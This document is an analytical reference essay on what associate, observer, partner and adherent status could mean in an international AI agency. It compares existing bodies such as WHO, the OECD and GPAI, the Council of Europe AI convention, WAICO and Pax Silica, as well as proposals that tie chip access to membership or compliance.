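# Associate, observer and partner status in an international AI agency

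## What it means to take part without being a full member

Associate, observer and partner status allow a state to take part in an international organisation without being a full member. Organisations use these terms loosely. An associate of one body may vote in committees and pay dues while an associate of another does neither, so an outsider can learn little from the name alone about the state's rights and obligations.

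An AI agency would have to choose its own version of these statuses. "AI agency" here means a proposed standing intergovernmental body that would set, and perhaps verify, rules for advanced AI. In 2023 three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to govern superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that proposal and argues that different tasks suit different memberships. Some tasks call for every government to take part, while others may be feasible only within a narrow coalition of states that share aims or hold the relevant technology. If that is right, an agency with several tasks would need to offer more than one kind of status.

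### Membership as a bundle

Membership of an international organisation consists of at least ten rights and duties, which a founding treaty can assign separately. Seven are rights: attending meetings, speaking, proposing, voting, holding office, seeing confidential information and receiving any benefits the organisation distributes. The other three are the duties to pay dues, accept the rules and accept inspection. In an AI agency, the benefits might be computing time or training for regulators, and the inspectors might visit data centres.

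Even a full member can lose some of its rights without losing its membership. Nine members of the World Health Organization (WHO), including Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, had no vote at its yearly assembly in May 2026 because they were behind with their dues, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

Lawyers sort the possible combinations into a few standard forms. *International Institutional Law*, a treatise by Schermers and Blokker (2025), divides participants into full members, associate members, partial members, affiliate members and observers. It has about 95 numbered paragraphs on full members and three on associates, which suggests that there is little general law on associates and that their status depends mostly on each organisation's own texts. Partners appear in a later chapter, on external relations, which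 fits this reference's use of "partner" for a state that cooperates with an organisation but stays outside it. The term "adherent" comes from practice and is not among the five categories.

| Status | Say in decisions | Information and benefits | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Attends, speaks, proposes, votes, can hold office | Full access, including confidential information | Dues, all the rules in the founding treaty, and inspection where the treaty provides for it |
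| Associate | Attends, speaks, often proposes; no full vote; office at most in lesser committees | Most documents; confidential information and benefits as its terms define | Usually dues, often reduced; the rules and inspections named in its terms |
| Observer | Attends, sometimes speaks; no vote or office | Open documents, few benefits | Usually none |
| Partner | A say within an agreed programme only | Whatever the programme shares | Whatever the programme requires, often part of its cost |
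| Adherent | No seat | Public guidance | Follows the rules by its own declaration; usually no dues, and inspection only by separate agreement |

Any status below the top row is a lower tier. The rows describe what is usual, and real cases stray from them.

WHO's associate status is an unusually precise treaty-based example. WHO's constitution leaves the Health Assembly to define the status, and the first Assembly did so on 21 July 1948 in a resolution that WHO's *Basic Documents* still reproduce. Associates can speak but not vote in the Assembly and its main committees. In most of the smaller committees, they can vote and hold office. They receive every document that members receive, and they can propose agenda items and send proposals to the Executive Board, but they cannot sit on it. They have the same obligations as members, except that WHO takes their status into account when it sets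 their dues. A 1949 resolution applied the same approach to the regional organisations, where associates have every right except a vote in plenary meetings and in the subdivisions that deal with finance or constitutional matters.

An associate member of the WHO has nearly all the duties of a full member but no vote when members decide about money and the constitution. By contrast, AMPEID's *Constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO)*, an online guide to the treaty, describes an associate in general as a state that does not take on all the obligations of an agreement. Both arrangements are called associate status, and the difference between them is most of what matters to a state weighing an offer.

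WHO's associates are territories that do not conduct their own foreign relations, so an AI agency would need to adapt the model for sovereign states. Five later Assemblies and six sessions of the Executive Board reviewed associates' rights and duties, and WHO left them unchanged every time. This is only one case, but whoever drafts such a status should probably not count on a later meeting to fix problems with it.

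Formal status is also a poor guide to influence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, let its observers and six states that were neither members nor observers help draft its 2024 convention on AI. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the negotiators held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors at the request of the United States, which was an observer. Few observers have that much influence, and the United States did not get it from the rules on observers.

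The clearest example of adherents is at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. By Natorski's count, its recommendation on AI had 47 adherents in 2024, nine of which, including Brazil and Argentina, were not OECD members.

### Four reasons for staying outside

A state may be outside an AI agency because it has no frontier AI, because it rejects the duties of membership, because existing members or its disputed legal status keep it out, or because it lacks money and staff. These four reasons call for different offers, though they look alike to the agency because the state is absent in each case.

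Most states have no frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to UN scientific panel findings reported in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Many countries also lack widespread internet access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online. Inspectors would find little to examine in a state without frontier AI, and its government mainly wants an agency to provide access to the technology and a say in the rules. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir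 and Hendrix, 2026) reports similar remarks from other governments.

The offer that suits these states gives them benefits and a right to make proposals from the start, but adds the heavier duties only when a training run or data centre exceeds a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a rule applies. Some of them may reach it sooner than expected. Most countries are now building computing capacity, and some are building models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A state can therefore host a data centre that matters to an agency long before it has a frontier model of its own.

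States that reject the duties pose nearly the reverse problem, because the two that matter most are the ones with the computing power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. It also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to training processes and confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). China's objection leaves some room, at least in principle, for checks that never touch the weights, while the American objection is to being bound at all. An observer seat would impose no duties on either country, so the agency would have nothing to verify. A narrower agreement, perhaps on reporting serious incidents, would impose some duty, but its benefits would have to be narrower too. If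 a state that refuses inspection receives everything an inspected member receives, the members have a reason to refuse inspection as well.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a jurisdiction kept out by its legal status. CNAS lists it with India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the few that run programmes in all three of computing power, models and data. But according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments could join the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, only as UN member states or UN observers, and Taiwan is neither. Taiwan has the capacity to take part, and nothing here suggests that it would refuse the duties. It needs a legal form, such as a technical agreement with the agency's secretariat under which it accepts rules and inspection without anyone taking a position on its statehood. WHO's associate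 status would not work, because it is meant for territories whose foreign relations are handled by another government.

Politics can also shut out states whose legal status nobody disputes. That risk grows as rival groupings form around China (WAICO) and the United States (Pax Silica). The Next Web described the pressure on countries in the headline *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

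Some states take part without full membership because they lack money and staff, but a lower tier is the wrong remedy for that. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva meeting, acknowledged criticism that it had not accommodated every member state and pointed to efforts to finance participation, according to the Global Network Initiative, an organisation that works on human rights in the technology sector. When an organisation charges for a seat, members that cannot or do not pay can lose their vote, as nine WHO members have. Demoting such a state to observer takes away its membership rights without easing the shortage. Travel funds, waived dues and experts shared among several small delegations would let it use a full seat.

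A state may have several of these reasons, and its reasons can change. For example, a poor state that builds a large data centre with foreign capital still has few officials to send to meetings, but it now has something for the agency to inspect.

### How many states are outside

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, counted the parties to seven prominent AI initiatives. Seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118, mainly in the global South, were parties to none. That leaves 68 of the 193 UN member states that had joined some but not all.

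The count of 118 absent countries depends on which initiatives were sampled. The advisory body chose only initiatives from outside the UN, and a footnote lists the exclusions: two General Assembly resolutions and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all 193 states then in UNESCO adopted that recommendation, although the United States, which was not a member at the time, has not. If the sample had included it, hardly any country would have counted as wholly absent. The 118 therefore measures absence from bodies and meetings that choose their participants, which is more useful for designing membership tiers but is a narrower claim than people often draw from the figure.

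Nobody seems to have repeated the count using the same method. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, still uses the figure of 118. It adds a 2025 index in which only six of 40 surveyed countries had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety.

Other recent figures suggest wider participation. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to the co-chairs' figures in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number at nearly 170. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* gives it as all 193 member states, which is closer to the number invited than the number that attended. Support for summit declarations also grew, from 28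 backers for the one issued at the first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, to 91 for the New Delhi declaration within days of its release in February 2026. The 91 include international organisations, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

Attending and signing are the easiest forms of participation, though, and drafting has been much more selective. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Gomez et al., 2026) notes that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

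### Two questions for an AI agency

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the central tension of the Geneva process is that its inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. One way around this is to offer tiers of participation instead of giving every state the same seat. A smaller group takes on binding duties, while the other states stay involved with lighter obligations.

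A lower tier of membership might bring a state under safety rules that it would otherwise ignore, or give it information and benefits it could not obtain alone. It might also do little more than increase attendance at meetings.

A lower tier may also lock states into second-class participation, where a government has to follow or pay for rules that it had little say in making. Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should not consist of inviting countries to the sidelines of meetings or asking them to sign agreements that others have already drafted. An observer can easily end up on the sidelines, and an adherent, by definition, signs up to the rules of a body in which it has no seat.

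## The statuses that AI bodies already offer

The newest AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), deals with the risk of second-class participation by offering nearly every state full membership. China proposed WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and doesn't test members' values or technical capacity. Older bodies, most of them led by Western governments, restrict full membership more and add observers, adherents and invited guests. These lower tiers differ widely in what they offer, and one or two offer more than their names suggest.

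### WAICO

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By early August there were 37 signatories, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. Sixteen were in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

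Any state may apply, but WAICO's Council has to approve the application. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It creates only two organs, a Council that decides and a Secretariat that carries out the decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the member states present and tries to reach consensus. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. With 38 members the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would then carry a decision if nobody abstained, which is fewer than half the members. (Magliveras puts the equivalent number for the original 29 signatories at 13, but two-thirds of a 20-state quorum rounds up to 14.)

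WAICO's dues follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. There are ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and WAICO's Council may also consider a state's level of development and capacity to pay. A poor state could therefore hold a full vote for a small contribution. The Council may also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals, as long as it does not distort the organisation's aims. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects, which Magliveras takes to include paid services for non-members. If he is right, a state could buy the services it wants from WAICO without holding any status there.

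WAICO members seem to take on few duties apart from paying dues. The organization's listed functions, all civilian, are matching suppliers of AI with buyers, training, coordinating standards and promoting open-source development. None involves inspection. A member can leave on a year's notice once it has settled what it owes.

The Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to SESEC. It will apparently also have to decide what observers can do. Demand from states may be modest, because most governments eligible for observer status could join instead. The status would mainly suit governments that want to follow the organisation's work without endorsing it. These may include EU members, which Magliveras expects to stay out because they already have a binding AI law. Observer status is unlikely to help Taiwan, which China does not accept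 as a state.

The first members could fill some of these gaps before most signatories have a vote. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Russia's government accepted it in a decree published on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). One more ratification would let WAICO begin work with three members, two of which would make a quorum. Magliveras worries that this would turn the organisation into a bilateral arrangement. The earliest members could also write the rules of procedure, set the scale of dues and define observer status. A signatory has no vote until it ratifies, even if it is called a founding member.

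### Adherents and equal footing at the OECD

A state outside the OECD can adhere to the organisation's 2019 recommendation on AI, join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or both. The OECD also has a general partner system that covers far more than AI.

Adherence is the lighter commitment. The recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five pieces of advice for national policy, none of them legally binding. An OECD committee reviews how adherents apply the text, but nobody inspects them. The OECD Council, where only OECD members vote, revised the text in May 2024, so adherents outside the OECD, such as Brazil and Argentina, had no vote on the new wording.

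Since merging with the OECD's own AI programme in July 2024, GPAI has given its members from outside the OECD the same formal say as the OECD's own members. Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI in 2020 as a forum for research and policy on responsible AI, with a commitment to the OECD's principles. The merger brought in the OECD members that had not yet joined, and the combined partnership had 44 member countries, including six from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI's observers can attend but take no part in decisions.

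The equal footing covers only GPAI's decisions. India can help choose the partnership's work programme, but the OECD Council still controls the recommendation that the partnership is based on. An AI agency housed inside an older organisation would face the same difficulty. Its founders could truthfully promise outsiders an equal vote in the agency while the host kept control of the budget or the underlying rules.

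### Taking part in a treaty without joining its host

The eleven non-member states that took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention gained a more durable right, to sign the treaty on the same terms as the Council's members. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

Other countries can join only after the convention is in force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites them with the consent of every existing party. No African state took part in the drafting, so any African government that wants to join will need such an invitation. The preamble in Council of Europe (2024) refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share" the parties' values, so the invitation is also meant to be selective. States that took part in the drafting gained the legal right to join without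 an invitation, in addition to any influence they had on the wording.

A non-member that ratifies the convention has more than observer status. It sits in the Conference of the Parties, which follows how the convention is working, and helps pay for the Conference's activities, in an amount it negotiates with the Committee of Ministers. It has no seat on the Committee, which approves amendments, but it can block an amendment because none takes effect until every party has accepted it. This gives a state more protection against others rewriting the rules it must follow than adherence to the OECD recommendation does.

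The drafting also shows how much observers' access can vary within one negotiation. Civil society groups took part alongside governments, and Rotenberg represented the Center for AI and Digital Policy on the drafting committee (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2025). But the closed-door stage that the United States had requested was open only to potential parties, those that might take on the treaty's duties. This excluded the non-governmental observers but not the American ones.

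### The safety institutes' network

Government institutes that test advanced AI models have an international network with almost no tier below full membership. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten were still its members in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work more closely, since members run joint tests of models and compare their methods.

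The network has no charter that sets out associate or observer status, though researchers have proposed tiers for it. A country without a testing institute has little to contribute to a joint test, which may be why the founders created no such status, but it could still learn from the results. Sharing test methods and findings with observers would have little downside for members, except where the findings revealed how to misuse a model. Kenya is the only African member, and other governments on the continent have no defined way to follow the work.

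### Pax Silica and its second text

The United States has built its main AI grouping around supply chains. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories by Brookings' count, and there were 25 by August. The new signatories included Germany, the EU, Argentina, Panama and Kazakhstan.

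Some governments take part without signing. More than 12 affiliate countries attended the June summit. The Netherlands attended the first summit as a participant and signed at the second, so participation can be a step towards signing. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement, which shows that Washington and its partners can find a legal workaround to include it. This was easier than it would be in an AI agency because the declaration is not binding.

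The June summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. At least 11 of those 35 had not signed the Declaration. On numbers alone, the Statement looks like a lighter commitment for states that are not ready to sign the Declaration.

The Statement does not work as a lower tier of the Declaration. A lower tier gives a state some defined relation to the group, such as a seat, a benefit, a duty, or a route to fuller membership. The Statement commits its signers to a pro-growth approach to AI, whereas the Declaration concerns supply chains, so signing the Statement does not amount to partly signing the Declaration. Funding is also tied to the Declaration. The State Department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million from a Pax Fund, starting with a pilot system to speed shipments of chips and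 minerals through Panama's ports. If the pilot succeeds, it will expand to other Pax Silica economies. A government that signed only the Statement has no evident claim to the funding or the shipping system.

The Statement may still help the United States find future partners, since it identifies at least 11 governments willing to endorse an American text. The affiliates are closer to a real lower tier, because they at least attend. Neither group has any published rights, and a state that moved from one to the other would find it hard to tell what it had gained.

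### The 2025 chip rule and its middle group

The United States had already tried sorting countries formally, with poor results. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could obtain advanced AI chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could obtain practically none. Every other country faced a limit on how many chips it could import.

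The limit for a middle-group country was roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, and companies that met strict security conditions could apply for much larger allowances. The rule thus gave the middle group some features of an associate tier, with partial benefits that grew as a state accepted more duties. But these countries had no equivalent of an associate's seat, and Washington alone assigned each country to a group and could move it to another.

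Governments that had thought of themselves as close allies quickly objected. The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 member states in the middle group and the other ten in the top group. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, placed below neighbouring Germany, also protested. The rule also created a practical problem for the EU's single market, because it treated a data centre differently depending on which member state it was in.

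Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the limits would send customers in middle-group countries to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had sales at stake, which is a reason for some caution about his forecast. But the Trump administration had a similar concern about the rule's effect on diplomacy. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly because the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

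The rule offers evidence on how states react to being placed in a middle tier, but not on whether the tier would have changed how they secured their chips, because the rule never took full effect. The middle group included countries with very different records, and there was no published test they could pass to move to the top. An agency could avoid at least that part of the problem by letting states choose a tier and stating in advance what would qualify them for a higher one.

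Many countries from the rule's old middle group have since joined Pax Silica or signed up to WAICO. Seven of Pax Silica's ten entrants in June 2026 came from that group: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, Kazakhstan and Panama. Most of WAICO's signatories did too, and none of the 37 on SESEC's list had been in the top group. This is weak evidence that the rule caused either result, because most of the world was in the middle group and WAICO's promise of development would have appealed to many of those countries anyway.

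### Fifteen bodies compared by entry rule

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the entry rules of AI bodies more systematically. The team, based mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, selected 15 prominent bodies and texts to represent four blocs: Western and like-minded, universal, regional in the global South, and China-led. They used public documents to code each one for who may join, how broad its membership is, and how much formal institutional structure it has.

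They also scored what each body emphasises. Each theme received 0, 0.5 or 1, and five themes went into a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a body leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one that it leans towards rights and safety.

| Entry rule | Bodies and texts, with orientation score |
|---|---|
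| Open to all states | WAICO (+2.0); China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (+1.5); UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation (+1.0); UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel (0.0) |
| Shared values | GPAI (−1.0); safety institutes' network (−1.0); G7 Hiroshima Process (−1.5); Council of Europe convention (−1.5) |
| Capability | OECD AI principles (−1.0) |
| Club | BRICS statement on AI (+2.0); Seoul summit declaration (−0.5); Bletchley summit declaration (−1.0) |
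| Regional | African Union AI strategy (+1.5); ASEAN guide (0.0); EU AI Act (−2.0) |

All four bodies that screen for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while none of the four bodies open to every state does. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine open membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a position that no established multilateral body holds.

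The index tilts slightly in favour of that conclusion. It adds three themes and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. WAICO's +2.0 is still well above that, and the gap between it and the Western bodies is too wide for the tilt to explain. The choice of cases matters more. One obvious omission is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that works on the digital divide. The paper defends leaving it out on the grounds that it is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI. Without it, no other body holds WAICO's position, but the claim then covers only bodies that make such rules.

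The larger limitation is that the draft dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, so its coding of WAICO is based on China's stated plans. It gives WAICO one point out of five for formal machinery, tied with the BRICS statement and China's earlier initiative for the lowest score in the set. The signed agreement provides for all five things the scale counts, which are a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, so on paper WAICO would now score at or near the top. The agreement also limits WAICO's openness, since the Council has to approve each applicant.

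The coding has another gap that matters for designing lower tiers. It records who may join but not what states that cannot fully join may do instead, so it can miss large differences in how two bodies with the same entry rule treat outsiders. The OECD principles are coded as gated by capability, although Brazil and other non-members adhere to them. The Council of Europe convention is coded as gated by values, although eleven non-members helped write it.

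### When a rival offers full membership

WAICO matters to any agency that hopes to attract states with a partner seat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner seat brings a state benefits worth 10 and duties with a burden of 6, for a net gain of 4. A WAICO seat brings the same state benefits worth 5 and a burden of 1, which is also a net gain of 4. If the state can hold both seats and their benefits are different, it gains 8, and WAICO does not reduce the value of the partner seat. If it can hold both but 3 of the agency's 10 points are for training courses that WAICO already provides, the partner seat adds only 1. If the state has to choose one body, the partner seat has no advantage over the WAICO seat.

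So far, states have mostly been able to combine full membership in a Chinese-led AI body with a seat in a Western-led one. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. SESEC's list of WAICO signatories includes Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, which made up half of GPAI's non-OECD members after its merger, and Kenya, which belongs to the safety institutes' network. This overlap could end if Washington, which is already pressing countries to pick a side, makes doing so a condition of access to chips or models. The partner seats that offer the least would be most at risk.

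How much the benefits overlap depends on who controls them. The United States has about five times China's share of the leading computing power, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Brookings, and a WAICO vote does not give a state access to American chips. Chinese benefits are often available to non-members. In CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that anyone can download and adapt the leading Chinese open-weight models. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, sees WAICO mostly as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. If both are right, many states could get the main benefits without joining, and membership would add mainly a vote and some goodwill.

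The vote may become more valuable. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the same collection that institutions shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Members could then promote WAICO's approach in other bodies. A state that wants to influence that process has a reason to join early, though SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the standards or adopt Chinese ones. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and supplies much of what it offers, and equal votes may not offset the influence this gives it.

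An AI agency could respond by asking less of its partners, but only within limits. WAICO asks little of its members partly because it has no inspections, and an agency that dropped its safety duties to compete would defeat its own purpose. It would do better to offer partners something that WAICO lacks, such as findings from tests of frontier models or help in securing a data centre, and to make the offer dependable. Blablová notes that abrupt changes in American policy on access to AI models may make China look like the steadier partner. A state whose chip allowance was set in January 2025 and scrapped in May has reason to ask who can withdraw a partner's benefits, and with how much notice.

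## What proposals for an AI agency offer states outside the core

Most proposals for an AI agency would use access to advanced chips or models to attract outside states. Some would give access to states that join, and others to states that regulate AI well enough. One proposal includes a body that could supply AI much as aid agencies supply vaccines. The arrangement chosen affects who can later withdraw access.

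### Access through membership

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would treat states according to whether they are members. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, and their treaty is meant to stop anyone from building it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025.

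Article I allows only parties to the treaty to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It denies non-parties access "for the safety of the Parties". Article VI sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties. Non-parties would also need the coalition's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, a category that includes the processors in most phones and laptops. A state that had not joined would face these restrictions even if it had never built an AI data centre.

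Non-parties could still rent computing time on supervised chips in a member state, because the draft does not forbid it. The commentary notes that the coalition could prohibit this too, and could stop non-parties from using AI models over the internet. Non-parties would therefore have no right to rent, and could do so only as long as the members tolerated it.

A party mainly receives permission to keep its chips, buy more, run existing models and train small ones. Permission to own a data centre is worth very little to a country that cannot afford one. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, but the articles on governance, training and chips create no fund or shared computing centre to provide them. Under Article XIII, parties get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

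### Access through compliance

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) tie access to how well a state regulates AI companies. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions and normally leave the companies to national regulators. States would first agree on minimum standards. One version would require licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Each government would then write the standards into law. Before certifying the jurisdiction, the IAIO would examine the law and the government's ability to enforce it.

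The certificate would be valuable because it protects a state's access to trade. Participating states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should have to adopt these restrictions to be certified itself. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, so each government is tempted to leave it to the others. Under this proposal, the punishment would already be in every certified state's law, and a government would have to act to avoid imposing it. If a few large markets left the arrangement, others might drop their restrictions too.

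The proposal has two versions of its import rule, and the choice between them would matter a great deal to poorer countries. In the first, participating states admit only AI products whose supply chains run entirely through certified jurisdictions. In the second, they require only that any AI used to develop a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. A software company in an uncertified country that builds its product on an American model could export under the second version but not the first.

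Certification would also not guarantee access to advanced chips. Trager and colleagues expect that countries would need certification to import the chips, but exporting states already apply other tests, so a country could rewrite its laws, pass the assessment and still fail to get them.

Deciding who passes would also be hard. Gomez et al. found in 2026 that middle powers' rules for general-purpose AI address almost the same four functions but take very different legal forms. Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions define which models they cover, but only the EU and South Korea do so by a property of the model, together with a numerical trigger. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. If the IAIO compared legal texts with a standard based on FLOP, most of these countries could fail at the start.

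Trager and colleagues' partial answer is to assess results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, judges the effectiveness of national systems by 11 outcomes. An AI agency could similarly certify two countries with different laws if both kept dangerous models under control. It would still have to define those outcomes, with much less experience to draw on than in banking.

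*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and a separate Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safeguards, monitor AI projects and promote access to AI. Under the agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could buy them again. The threat of losing access would remain effective because stockpiled chips would go out of date within a few years or even months.

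The agreement needs few active participants because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the key steps in the supply chain. It would also affect far fewer goods than the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because the newest AI chips make up, by Belfield and co-authors' estimate, less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield briefly raises the option of partial access, in which manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This would make the chip a poor choice for the large clusters that train frontier models. Participating states could then sell the limited chips to countries that did not qualify for the normal ones. An agency could use this idea to create an associate tier, which would give useful hardware to states that cannot yet meet all the safeguards.

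One objection is that such an agreement would repeat the unfairness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. Belfield replies that American export controls already cut off access to advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least offer a way to regain it. This reply works fairly well for China but is less convincing for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield names as large importers without an effective system for regulating frontier AI. They can often obtain chips by dealing with Washington directly, so the agreement could add another condition to their access.

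### Access according to need

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies modelled partly on Gavi, the vaccine alliance. It might not require states to join an agency or follow its rules. The Collaborative would buy or develop AI systems for societies that private companies serve badly, for instance because existing systems work poorly in the local language or cost too much. It would also have to pay for education and infrastructure, since people without them can do little with access to a model.

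In a second, more speculative version, states receive the Collaborative's technology as a reward for joining an agreement, such as one on stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Ho and colleagues present the two versions together, but a poor state that declined the agreement would be among the first to receive the technology under the development version and would get nothing under the second. The founders would have to choose between the versions or offer a basic package to all states and a more advanced one to states that accept duties.

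Security concerns limit how much the basic package could offer. The most capable models are general-purpose, so a system that helps a health ministry might also help someone design a weapon. Supervised access to a model would be safer than a copy of its weights, but it would leave the recipient dependent on the service's operator.

### What outside states would owe

Scher and colleagues would place the same duties on every party, but most depend on how much computing power a state has. Each party would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. It would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A country with no clusters above that size would have almost no duties to carry out.

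The threshold is low, however. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities could afford, and they could complete a 10²² FLOP training run in about a week. Anything larger would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A university in Brazil or Kenya could therefore need permission from two foreign governments for a modest research project.

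Ordinary parties would owe no dues, because the coalition's budget would come from the members of its Executive Council. This would remove a barrier for poor states, but it would also weaken their claim to a say in how the coalition spends its budget.

A state could not escape the central duty by staying out, because Article XII lets parties act against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions would normally come first, with cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. A treaty does not ordinarily bind states that have not accepted it, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence and read it as covering pre-emptive action, a reading many governments would dispute. To leave, a party would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or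 make them permanently unusable.

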